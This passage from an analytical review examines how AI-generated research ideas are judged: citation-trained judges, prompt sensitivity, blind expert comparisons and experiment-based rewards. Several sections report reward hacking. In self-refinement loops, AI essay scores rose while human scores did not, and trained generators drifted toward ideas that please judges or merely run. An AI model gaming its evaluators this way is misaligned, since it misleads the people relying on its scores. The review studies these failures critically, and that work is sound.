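Developers can also train the judge on a signal from outside the system, so that its standards do not depend only on another model's preferences. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations as this signal. Its training data consisted of about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The judge, based on Qwen, read the titles and abstracts of both papers and earned a reward for correctly predicting which had more citations.

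A judge with 4 billion parameters improved from 58.1% to 77.3% accuracy on this task. One with 30 billion reached 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. A prediction counted as correct only if the judge gave the right answer with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The smaller judge did equally well on papers published in 2025, later than any of its training examples, and could often tell highly rated ICLR submissions from poorly rated ones. It was much less accurate on biology preprints, at 56.3%.

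The smaller judge then supplied the reward for a generator, which read a highly cited paper and proposed eight follow-up ideas. The judge compared all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. For the final evaluation, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted between an idea from the trained generator and one from the original model. The larger trained generator, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of the time across 200 papers.

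Much of this gain did not require the citation data. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with the original Qwen model as judge, before any training on citation pairs. The resulting generator won 73.0% of its comparisons, 23 percentage points above an even split, compared with 31.5 points above for the main generator. The win rates fit two explanations. The original model may already have been well able to recognize promising research, or training a generator on one language model's judgments may produce ideas that other language models also rate highly.

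The final evaluation is only partly independent of the training. None of the three voting models supplied the reward, and none belongs to the Qwen family. But they received the same prompt as the reward judge, asking which of two papers had more citations, so the generator had trained on the question that decided its final score. If all four models overrate abstracts that promise a "unified framework", for example, training would produce more of these abstracts and the win rate would rise.

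Tong and colleagues defend the voting panel by showing that it picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. However, real abstracts usually describe finished work. A claim of a large improvement may predict citations when someone has achieved it, but a generator can write the same claim without doing the research. Citations shaped how the judge rates published papers, and the generated ideas have no citations. The researchers acknowledge that they relied mainly on AI evaluators and did not test the ideas experimentally.

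The trained generator also competed directly against the three voting models. It won 61.0% of its matches against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. In each match, one of the three votes came from the same model line as the opponent, so any self-preference probably lowered the trained generator's win rates somewhat. The shared prompt remains a problem for this comparison.

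### Rewriting until the judge approves

Rewriting can inflate scores even without training. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 10% of weak drafts, and a system can submit up to ten drafts of each idea. If the judge's mistakes on successive drafts are independent, about 65% of weak ideas will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, successive drafts are similar, so the mistakes are not independent and simply retrying helps less. But a generator that receives the judge's comments can aim its changes at whatever raises the score.

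*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with college application essays. One copy of a model scored an essay and suggested changes, then another copy rewrote it, and they repeated this cycle five times. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. People with a background in the humanities, three per essay, then scored every version by that rubric without seeing the earlier drafts.

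With GPT-3.5 both writing and judging, the AI judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. After the essays were rewritten, the AI scores rose well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only area where both sets of scores kept improving. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

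The gap between AI and human scores depended on what the judge could see. The judge inside the loop saw earlier drafts and its own feedback on them. When Pan and colleagues had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without that history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. For the judge inside the loop, the gap grew when it and the writer both saw three earlier rounds instead of one, and was no longer statistically significant when they could see different numbers of rounds.

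Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and judge made the same mistakes about quality because they were the same model. But the fresh judge was also the same model and used the same rubric, so a fixed misunderstanding of the rubric should have inflated its scores too. The shared history seems to have mattered more. A judge that has just recommended more vivid detail may give the writer credit for adding it, even if the essay is no better.

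For research ideas, this suggests using a fresh judge that sees only the final text. That is easy to do and removes the error that builds up during the conversation, but it leaves the judge's stable bias in place.

Rewriting can also improve ideas, as it seems to have done in MotivGraph-SoIQ and in Zhang's experiment with a small Qwen model. A score from inside the loop reflects both this improvement and any inflation.

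### Adjusting the judge until the verdicts look right

Developers who build their own judge choose its model and wording, whether to give it related papers, and how to count ties. Sternlicht and colleagues measured how much such choices affect judgments of novelty. They tested six judges, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and usually changed one thing at a time.

A small change in the prompt had the largest effect. One version told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another version asked only which idea was novel. When GPT-5.4 compared highly rated human ideas with generated ones, it preferred the human idea 93.5% of the time with the first version and 40.9% with the second. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right, so the judge was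 unstable whether or not the human ideas were really more novel.

The mistakes were probably the AI judge's and not errors in the labels. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs of ideas blind, including 25 that the researchers had chosen because the judge disagreed with the labels. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel, though this is only one person's opinion.

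The prompt that mentioned reviewers improved all six judges on these pairs, which may be partly because it encouraged them to guess which idea came from a real conference paper. That would help when comparing human ideas with generated ones, but not when comparing two generators.

Tests on published papers would not have revealed the problem with GPT-5.4. When both ideas came from human papers, switching between the two prompts changed its accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. On pairs with generated ideas, GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to the prompt than Claude Opus 4.6. Removing a set of instructions, including a warning against crediting routine combinations of known methods, made little difference on most human pairs but made every judge perform worse when one idea was generated. A developer who doesn't think to include such a warning may therefore give generated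 ideas an advantage.

The usual remedies helped little. Giving the judges five related abstracts significantly improved the scores of only some, by at most 16 points, and sometimes caused new mistakes. For example, GPT-5.4 initially rejected a generated proposal about modeling taste and smell as "a broad composition of known components", but judged it novel after seeing five related papers, none of which covered the whole proposal. A newer OpenAI model with unlimited web searches scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the simpler retrieval method, at about ten times the cost. Reducing the judges' reasoning effort lowered their scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them.

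The choice of prompt can also determine which of two systems looks better. Sternlicht and colleagues had each judge compare 154 pairs of ideas. Each pair had one idea by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, both written for the same broad research area. For three of the judges, the table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the Opus idea, with ties not counted as wins.

| AI judge | Detailed novelty criteria | "Reviewers found one novel" | "Which is novel?" | "Reviewers found one more novel" |
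|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3% | 66.9% | 60.4% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.7% | 50.0% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.6% | 66.2% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, a developer could report that the Opus system wins either 38% or 67% of the time. Ties probably explain part of this range. In the comparisons between human and generated ideas, Sonnet rated 35% of pairs as ties with the detailed criteria and 12% when the prompt said that reviewers had found one idea novel. GPT-5.4's totals were much steadier here, although it was unstable in the other experiment, so a judge that is stable on one comparison may not be stable on another.

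This freedom can produce a favorable result even when two systems are equally good. Suppose the new system's win rate averages 50% across reasonable prompts, with a standard deviation of 5 points between prompts. A developer who tries ten prompts and reports the most favorable result should expect it to be about 1.54 standard deviations above average, or 50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%. Testing more ideas will not fix this, because it reduces sampling noise but not the differences between prompts.

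This can happen without the developer intending it. Suppose the first version of a judge ranks the developer's new system below an older one. The developer reads the verdicts, finds that the judge penalized some good ideas for being short, and corrects the judge's prompt. The new system now ranks first. The correction may be reasonable, but if the new system had ranked first from the start, the developer would have had less reason to read the verdicts and would probably have missed any mistakes in its favor. Over several rounds, the developer removes the errors that hurt the new system and leaves those that help it.

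Salimi and colleagues mostly adjusted their judge in the other direction in *Debate as Reward*. They looked for ideas it had wrongly accepted and made it stricter toward their own generator. This judge supplied only the training reward, while a different model and human experts produced the final scores. The repeated adjustments therefore cast more doubt on the judge's perfect precision than on the reported gain in novelty.

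## Blind expert comparisons of ideas that AI judges prefer

Blind reviewers can check an AI judge's choices because they are less likely than another model to make the same mistakes. In several studies, experts preferred human work that AI judges ranked below AI output. But experts disagree with each other, and the design of the best-known comparison exaggerates the gap between its experts and AI judges.

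### Research questions by GPT-5.5 and by published authors

That comparison is part of RQ-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026). The benchmark uses research questions instead of full ideas, so a judge does not have to assess a method or its feasibility. The questions come from 746 computer science papers from 2025 and 2026, all published in a conference or journal and among the most cited 10% in their subfields. Language models identified the earlier work that had most influenced each paper, the gaps its authors saw in that work, and the questions they set out to answer. People checked a random 50 of the resulting 1,434 questions against the papers and approved all 50.

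Six models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three smaller open-weight models) then read the same earlier work and wrote five questions for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored the questions as judges, from 0 to 3 on originality, how well they addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. For non-obviousness, 0 means the next experiment any reader would propose, and 3 means an unexpected angle with no hint of it in the earlier work.

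For 50 of the cases, two experts compared one of GPT-5.5's questions with the authors' question on non-obviousness, without knowing which was which.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

In one case the earlier work was the AlphaZero paper, about a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. GPT-5.5's question was how to change the program's inputs and scoring so that it could handle a particular shogi rule. The later paper's question was how to build tree search into the training of language models, to give them feedback on each step of their reasoning. Both experts preferred the later paper's question, while both AI judges preferred GPT-5.5's.

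Both judges ranked GPT-5.5 above the model from their own family, so self-preference does not explain their choices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rated Gemini's questions slightly less obvious than its own. A general preference for AI wording is also unlikely to explain the choices, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had worded the authors' questions. The judges may share an error that favors GPT-5.5, or GPT-5.5 may have written the best questions of the six models.

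The authors' questions had some advantages with the experts. They came from successful papers in the experts' own fields, which the experts may have recognized. The authors could also draw on anything they knew, while the generators were told not to introduce themes from outside the papers they read. The result therefore does not show that a typical researcher's question is better than GPT-5.5's.

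### Agreement within and between the two groups

The two experts agreed on 60% of the cases, and the two AI judges on 52%. Agreement between an expert and a judge ranged from 22% to 40%. These figures depend heavily on how often each evaluator chose each side, so they don't by themselves show that the experts and the AI judges have different ideas of what is obvious. The last column of the table gives the agreement expected if each evaluator had kept its overall proportions but assigned its verdicts to the cases at random.

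| Evaluators | Observed agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

Every pair agreed slightly more often than chance would predict, so almost all of the difference between the experts and the AI judges was in which side they favored overall. This difference matters for any comparison between human and AI questions, but much less for choosing among GPT-5.5's own five questions.

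### What choosing the best of five does to the win rates

RQ-Bench counts a win for the generator if the highest-scoring of its five questions beats the authors' single question. If a judge had no preference and there were no ties, each of the six questions would be equally likely to score highest, so the generator would win five times in six, or 83% of the time. A win rate of 82% is therefore no evidence that the judge prefers a typical generated question.

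Scores from 0 to 3 produce many ties, which lower the expected win rate. One way to allow for them is to count a tie as half a win for each side. If the judge has no preference, the authors' share of the wins should then be at least 16.7%, and more if three or more questions often tie for first. A share below 16.7% would be a sign that the judge favors the generated questions. The table counts ties this way for the non-obviousness scores across the whole benchmark, with all six questions judged together.

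| Generator | Wins, Gemini judging | Authors' share | Wins, DeepSeek judging | Authors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.3% | 14.5% | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7% | 21.0% | 52.8% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.9% | 21.2% | 48.3% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.9% | 26.5% | 49.5% | 31.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.5% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 39.5% | 50.1% | 31.2% | 48.1% |

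Only GPT-5.5 with Gemini judging falls below 16.7%, and not by much. When Gemini judged Qwen3-30B's questions, the authors' question beat all five outright in 39.6% of cases, so Gemini clearly preferred it to a typical Qwen question. Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that AI judges heavily favor generated questions, but most of the win rates they report are compatible with no preference or with a preference for the authors' questions.

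The experts saw only one of GPT-5.5's five questions in each case. The paper calls it the best of the five but does not explain how the researchers chose it. In one published example, it is the question an AI judge had ranked highest, so a judge probably made the choice in the other cases too. If so, GPT-5.5 should have won more than half of the experts' comparisons, assuming its typical question was as good as the authors' and the judge chose better than chance. It won 7 and lost 39 with the first expert, a gap too large to be chance, and won 19 and lost 28 with the second, which could easily be chance.

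The gap between 82% and 14% therefore has two causes. The first expert thought less of GPT-5.5's questions, and the AI judge's figure is inflated because the same scores were used to choose the winning question and then reported as the result. Comparing the authors' question with one generated question picked at random would separate the two effects.

### Narrow questions and a broader prompt

The experts described many of GPT-5.5's questions as narrow and too closely tied to the papers it had read. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the same AI judges score how much each question depended on a particular earlier paper. On the 50 cases, Gemini rated the authors' question less dependent 82% of the time and DeepSeek 90%. The judges could evidently detect this dependence, but the novelty rubric did not include it.

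Sinhahajari and colleagues also report that these narrowness verdicts matched the first expert's views on non-obviousness in 72% to 76% of cases, and the second expert's in 46% to 50%. However, a rule that always chose the authors' question would have matched the first expert 78% of the time and the second 56%, so the verdicts are weak evidence that narrowness explains the experts' choices in individual cases.

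A second experiment removed the instructions that had kept the generator close to its sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions became about as broad as the authors', but the Gemini judge's average non-obviousness score for them fell from 1.81 to 1.46. A developer choosing between the two prompts by novelty score would keep the one that produced narrower questions. On 50 new cases, the two experts still preferred the authors' question 62% and 56% of the time. DeepSeek chose the generated question in 40% of cases and the authors' in 38%, while Gemini chose its own model's question in 50% and the authors' in 22%.

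### An AI selector and a human selector with the same ideas

RQ-Bench compares AI questions with human ones, so it cannot show whether a person would have chosen better from the AI's output. The 2024 study by Si and colleagues can, because its first author and its AI ranker each chose 49 ideas from the same pool. Blind reviewers then scored both sets from 1 to 10, along with 49 ideas written by researchers.

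| Measure | Written by researchers | AI ideas, chosen by the AI ranker | AI ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The ideas chosen by a person scored higher on all five measures. The largest difference was 0.49 points, in the overall score. This understates the effect of who chose the ideas, because 17 ideas were in both sets with the same reviews. Among the other 32 in each set, the person's choices averaged about 0.75 points higher than the ranker's. That is a little over twice the standard error if these ideas varied as much as the full sets, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

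The choice of selector also changed a main conclusion, whether AI ideas scored higher overall than the researchers' ideas. AI ideas chosen by the ranker led by 0.17 points, which could easily be chance. When a person chose the AI ideas, they led by 0.66 points, and the lead was statistically significant in two of the study's three tests. AI ideas were rated significantly more novel with either selector.

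The ranker did not choose at random, though. Its selection shared 17 ideas with the human's, whereas two independent random selections from about 200 distinct ideas per topic would have shared only about two. The study had no randomly chosen set of AI ideas, so it cannot show how much the ranker improved on a random draw. It also tested only one human selector, who had helped design the study and may have known better than most what reviewers in the field would like.

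### How well AI judges predict expert votes

Ideation Arena provides a much larger sample of expert opinion. Chen and colleagues gave 14 language models and 10 agent systems the titles and abstracts of the papers that a real paper cited, and asked each for a new research proposal. None of the systems could search for anything else. Experts in the topic then compared two proposals at a time and chose a winner, a tie or "both bad".

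Some agent systems meant to improve a model's ideas made them worse, according to the experts. ResearchAgent running on DeepSeek V3.2 had a rating of 910.6, compared with 1099.5 for the model alone. The experts in *Debate as Reward* also rated ResearchAgent below the plain model it ran on.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether AI judges could predict the experts' votes, with half credit for ties. On overall quality, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 72.6%, and the other 13 judges scored between 59.5% and 68.8%. Random guessing would score 50.6%. The judges were weakest on feasibility, where even Gemini scored only 64.6%.

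As with IdeaScientist's judges, much of this accuracy could come from recognizing which system is generally stronger. The published ratings imply that always choosing the higher-rated system's proposal would score about 72% if all pairs of systems met equally often. This rule has a slight advantage because the ratings were fitted to the same votes, but the best AI judge did only about as well, and the others did worse. These results therefore do not show how well the judges could choose among ideas from a single system.

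Models that wrote good proposals were not necessarily good at judging them. Among the 14 models without an agent system, GPT-5.1 ranked first as a generator and ninth as a judge, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth as a generator and first as a judge. Several middle-ranked judges were within about a point of each other, so GPT-5.1's exact rank as a judge means little. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about choosing a judge by how well it generates proposals, even though the two abilities go together on mathematics and programming problems.

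### Other comparisons of AI judges and people

Literature reviews are a more extreme example of an AI judge favoring AI text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts about which reviews covered the important papers, which is easier to check than overall usefulness.

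Some studies find better agreement. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) compared generated proposals with real ones and found that AI judges agreed with human annotators 77% of the time on likely impact and 72% on originality, with about 60 comparisons for each. These rates depend on how lopsided the choices are. If the judges and the annotators each favored the same side 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance.

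*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five experts assess each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The AI judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, which was more often than two experts matched each other. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. Ten pairs is a small sample, and the reports described completed research, so both the experts and the judge had more evidence than they would for an untested idea.

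An AI judge can also prefer the human idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) took early versions of 26 ideas that later became papers. For each, it compared the version the authors went on to pursue with one that a language model had rewritten in a single attempt. The same model wrote out both versions in the same format, without results. A newer model then judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

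| Criterion | Preferred the authors' version | Preferred the AI rewrite | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The 19 to 3 result for novelty is the opposite of what RQ-Bench seems to show. One likely reason is that the AI had only one attempt here, so the judge could not choose the best of five. The judge's training data may also have included some of the published papers, which would have helped the authors' versions. No experts rated the pairs, so the study shows that AI judges do not always prefer generated ideas, but not that this judge was right.

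Giving the judge access to related literature narrowed the authors' lead on novelty to 13–9. The search often found other recent work that resembled the authors' specific claims, while some of the rewrites made claims too vague to match anything. Among the pairs that the judge decided both times, it changed its choice in only four, but all four changes favored the rewrite. Li and Chen recommend that a judge treat a claim with no matching literature as unsupported rather than new.

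### Noise, drift and imperfect blinding

Expert ratings of untested ideas are noisy. Si and colleagues measured agreement of only 56.1% between the two halves of their reviewers, compared with 66.0% for reviewers of full papers at the NeurIPS conference and 71.9% at ICLR. They attribute the difference mainly to the lack of experimental results. In Ideation Arena, two experts gave the same verdict on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study also paid little attention to feasibility. Their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with feasibility, compared with 0.85 with excitement.

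Experts also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University gave 7,938 ratings in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. Researchers' overall ratings of the repeated idea had a correlation of about 0.59 between rounds. A change of up to 4.4 points on the ten-point scale in one person's rating could be ordinary inconsistency.

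Despite the title, the study has stronger evidence of inconsistency than of drift. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.12 to 1.01, included zero. Between rounds, the researchers tuned an AI selector to the first set of ratings, and the ideas it then chose scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. When they adjusted for possible drift by subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, though the interval, from −0.77 to 0.45, still includes a gain of 0.29. A developer can avoid the problem by having experts rate the old and new ideas in the same session, in random order.

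Blinding can also fail. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had reviewers rate AI proposals and recent papers without naming the source, then guess which were AI-generated. In both comparisons, reviewers rated the AI proposals lower than the human work and were more likely to label them AI-generated, by 46 and 49 percentage points. The low ratings may therefore partly reflect a dislike of AI text, though reviewers may also have guessed "AI" because the ideas were weak. Rewriting every idea in a common style, as the 2024 study did, can help. In a small test there, experts distinguished AI ideas from human ones with 50% accuracy, the same as chance.

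### Why a noisy panel can correct a biased judge

An AI judge can be more consistent than an individual expert and still be a worse guide. Si and colleagues warn that replacing human reviewers with AI may mean "trading variance for bias". Averaging more ratings reduces variance but not bias.

The judge in the earlier example adds 0.8 points to anything that reads like AI text, so it puts AI ideas 0.3 points ahead of human ones when they should be 0.5 behind. Scoring more pairs doesn't reduce this bias. Suppose experts don't share it, but each of their ratings has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, roughly the figure in the Duke study. If one expert rates each idea, the rating error in the average difference between AI and human ideas has a standard deviation of 1.6 × √2 / √n for n pairs. That is 0.8 points for eight pairs, the same size as the judge's bias, and 0.16 for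 200 pairs. With 200 pairs, the panel would almost certainly put the human ideas ahead, leaving aside chance differences in which ideas were sampled.

When an AI judge selects the ideas, the experts' random errors make the measured gain less precise but do not inflate it on average.

Experts' choices can also carry a fair amount of information even when the experts often disagree. If there are no ties and experts make mistakes independently, two experts who each pick the better of two ideas 68.4% of the time will agree on only 56.8% of pairs (0.684² + 0.316²), the same rate as in Ideation Arena. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of five such experts would be right about 82% of the time.

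Experts share some mistakes that a larger panel will not remove. Among proposals from systems with similar ratings, Chen and colleagues found that experts chose the longer one for overall quality 55.8% of the time, and AI judges chose it in 58.9% of their decisive verdicts. If length itself sways both groups, a generator that learns to write longer proposals could raise its scores with either group without having better ideas.

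## What happens when ideas are carried out or checked against later research

The way a proposal reads can sway both experts and AI judges, so their scores may change once somebody tries the idea. Outcome-based checks test ideas against what happens later, such as experimental results or publications. When researchers carried out a set of AI and human ideas, the AI ideas lost the lead that experts had given them beforehand. Outcome-based checks depend less on anyone's taste in proposals, but they are expensive, and some still rely on AI judgment at a later stage.

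### Scores before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, took ideas from the 2024 study and paid other researchers to carry them out. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with researchers' ideas. Participants chose topics, then received a random idea from those topics without knowing where it came from. They spent 103 hours on average, and each submitted code and a short paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the results.

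| Measure, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas went from leading on every measure to trailing on every measure, but none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. If all 181 reviews count separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty, but this overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent. The study shows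 that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it does not establish that they ended up worse.

Human experts, not AI judges, gave the scores before execution. They rated the AI ideas more than a point higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, but the experiments did not confirm that advantage. Blind expert review can remove an AI judge's bias toward its own output and still give a poor estimate of an idea's value.

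Selection may be part of the reason. A selector had picked the AI ideas from a large pool based on their proposals, while each human participant had written only one idea. If the same features of a proposal raise both the selector's and the experts' scores, their errors will be correlated, and the experts will overrate the selected ideas too. Alternatively, AI ideas in general may turn out worse than their proposals suggest. The study did not include randomly chosen AI ideas, so it cannot separate these explanations.

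In their comments before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work, and one called an AI idea's success "pretty hard to predict". Afterward, almost all of them discussed the results, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs. One reviewer found that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than prompting a model to show empathy. Another AI proposal had called for a dataset that does not exist.

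The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because an experiment does not make a method less original. Time alone cannot explain it, since the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of the rest of the project. If so, this may also explain some of the fall in excitement.

Experts' scores before execution also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement scores on AI ideas, it was −0.32, though with only 24 ideas this is compatible with no relationship. Noise in the ratings also makes any real relationship look weaker. If 40% of the variation in the earlier scores and 50% of the variation in the later ones reflected real differences between ideas, even a perfect underlying relationship would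 produce a correlation of only √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.45.

All the ideas concerned prompting, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the fall may be larger or smaller in other fields or with newer models. Researchers also spent longer on the human ideas, averaging 113 hours compared with 94 for the AI ideas, although reviewers rated the quality of the two groups' code equally. Testing the 43 ideas cost roughly $123,000, or $2,900 each, before computing costs, at the study's rates of $20 an hour, a $600 bonus and $50 per review.

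### Whether AI ratings predict results

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI ratings of ideas predict how well they work, using seven problems from machine-learning competitions, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data. AI agents proposed and coded their own methods, and a hidden test measured how well the methods worked. OpenAI's o1 then described the idea behind each solution and rated it from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Its ratings of innovativeness had a rank correlation of −0.06 with measured effectiveness, so they were almost useless for predicting which solutions would work. Letting o1 see the code made little difference.

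o1 may still have judged novelty correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of evaluation methods that effectiveness is not a measure of novelty, and an original method can easily fail. But the result is a reason not to use a novelty score to pick the ideas most likely to succeed. There was also little success to predict, since the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. Many solutions did worse than the baseline, though o1 often rated them favorably. In one of the setups, o1 had also supplied the ideas, so it was generator, interpreter and judge.

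*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI selection more directly. Five language models proposed methods for 12 tasks, ranging from gene-expression analysis to spacecraft trajectories, and the researchers ran the code for each proposal. They asked which selectors would have kept the most successful 5% of 5,783 proposals. Several selectors were ordinary AI judges working from a prompt, including one that ran a Swiss tournament much like the one in the 2024 study. Another was a language model they had trained on the results of 40,733 other proposals.

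When the trained selector discarded half of the proposals, it kept 82% of the most successful ones. Discarding half at random would keep 50%. The prompted judges kept fewer than the trained selector, even though they could read each proposal's code. Showing a judge four similar proposals along with their results did not significantly improve its performance.

The trained selector had learned from the same 12 tasks, so some of its advantage comes from information about what works on those tasks, which no judge could get from reading a proposal. The experiment does not show that the selector could pick good ideas for a new problem. Xu and colleagues also report that it kept 79% of the most "creative" proposals. The 82% figure depends only on how well the code performed, but the creativity score behind the 79% figure includes an AI judge's opinion of how obvious each idea is.

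### Experimental results as the reward

A system can also use experimental results to select ideas or as a reward in training. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built software that turns written ideas into code and runs them on a large scale. The ideas were for training a small language model faster and for improving a standard method of teaching a model mathematics. The software scored each idea by the trained model's prediction error or its accuracy on math questions, so no AI judge decided which ideas were good. The same experiments form a chapter of Yang's thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026).

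Language models proposed new ideas over ten rounds, using these scores from earlier rounds as feedback. The best idea raised accuracy on the math problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. On the other task, the best recipe cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. Searching with feedback also found better training recipes than generating the same number of ideas without feedback and keeping the best.

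The researchers then used the same scores to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write better ideas. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 for math accuracy and from 0.194 to 0.246 for training speed, which was scored as 1 divided by the prediction error. But the best score in each batch showed no clear upward trend on either problem, and the best idea usually matters more than the average one to someone looking for a discovery.

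Most of the improvement may have come from writing ideas that were easier to code. An idea that failed to run scored zero, so the average depended on how many ideas ran as well as how good they were. If every idea that ran had only matched the 48% baseline on the math problem, an increase from 53% to 71% in the share that ran would have raised the average from 0.253 to 0.343 without any idea becoming more effective.

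The model's behavior fits this explanation. On the training-speed problem, 51 of the first 128 ideas either replaced one standard component with another or averaged saved versions of the model, both simple changes. By the end, 119 of 128 did. Ideas that followed longer reasoning had more often failed to run, and the model learned to reason less. A reward based on real results keeps an AI judge's preferences out of training, but the generator can still learn to favor safe ideas.

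Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. In their system, MLE-Ideator, one model gives advice and another writes the code. During training, the adviser earned 1 point if its idea improved the current solution, 0 if it did not or if the code failed, and −1 if the advice was in the wrong format. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 situations from ten data-science competitions, then tested it on 51 others. The table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the code, on a scale where 0 is the worst human score and 100 the best.

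| Adviser | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Small Qwen model, untrained | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Small Qwen model, trained | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5 | 60.9 |

Here training raised both the average and the best result. One likely reason is that the adviser was trained on a thousand different situations, while the Qwen model in the earlier experiment was trained on a single prompt and could settle on a few ideas that always worked. The best of three runs is also easier to raise than the best of more than a hundred. The trained adviser's ideas shifted toward preparing data and designing input features, which had worked better than changes to how the model was trained.

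Even here, results can improve without a better idea. In a test on 22 easier tasks, the researchers replaced the adviser with a fixed message telling the coding model to keep improving its solution. The average score rose from 69.7 to 75.0, compared with 80.1 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave real advice. About half of the apparent benefit of advice therefore came from telling the coding model to keep working.

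### Matching ideas to later papers

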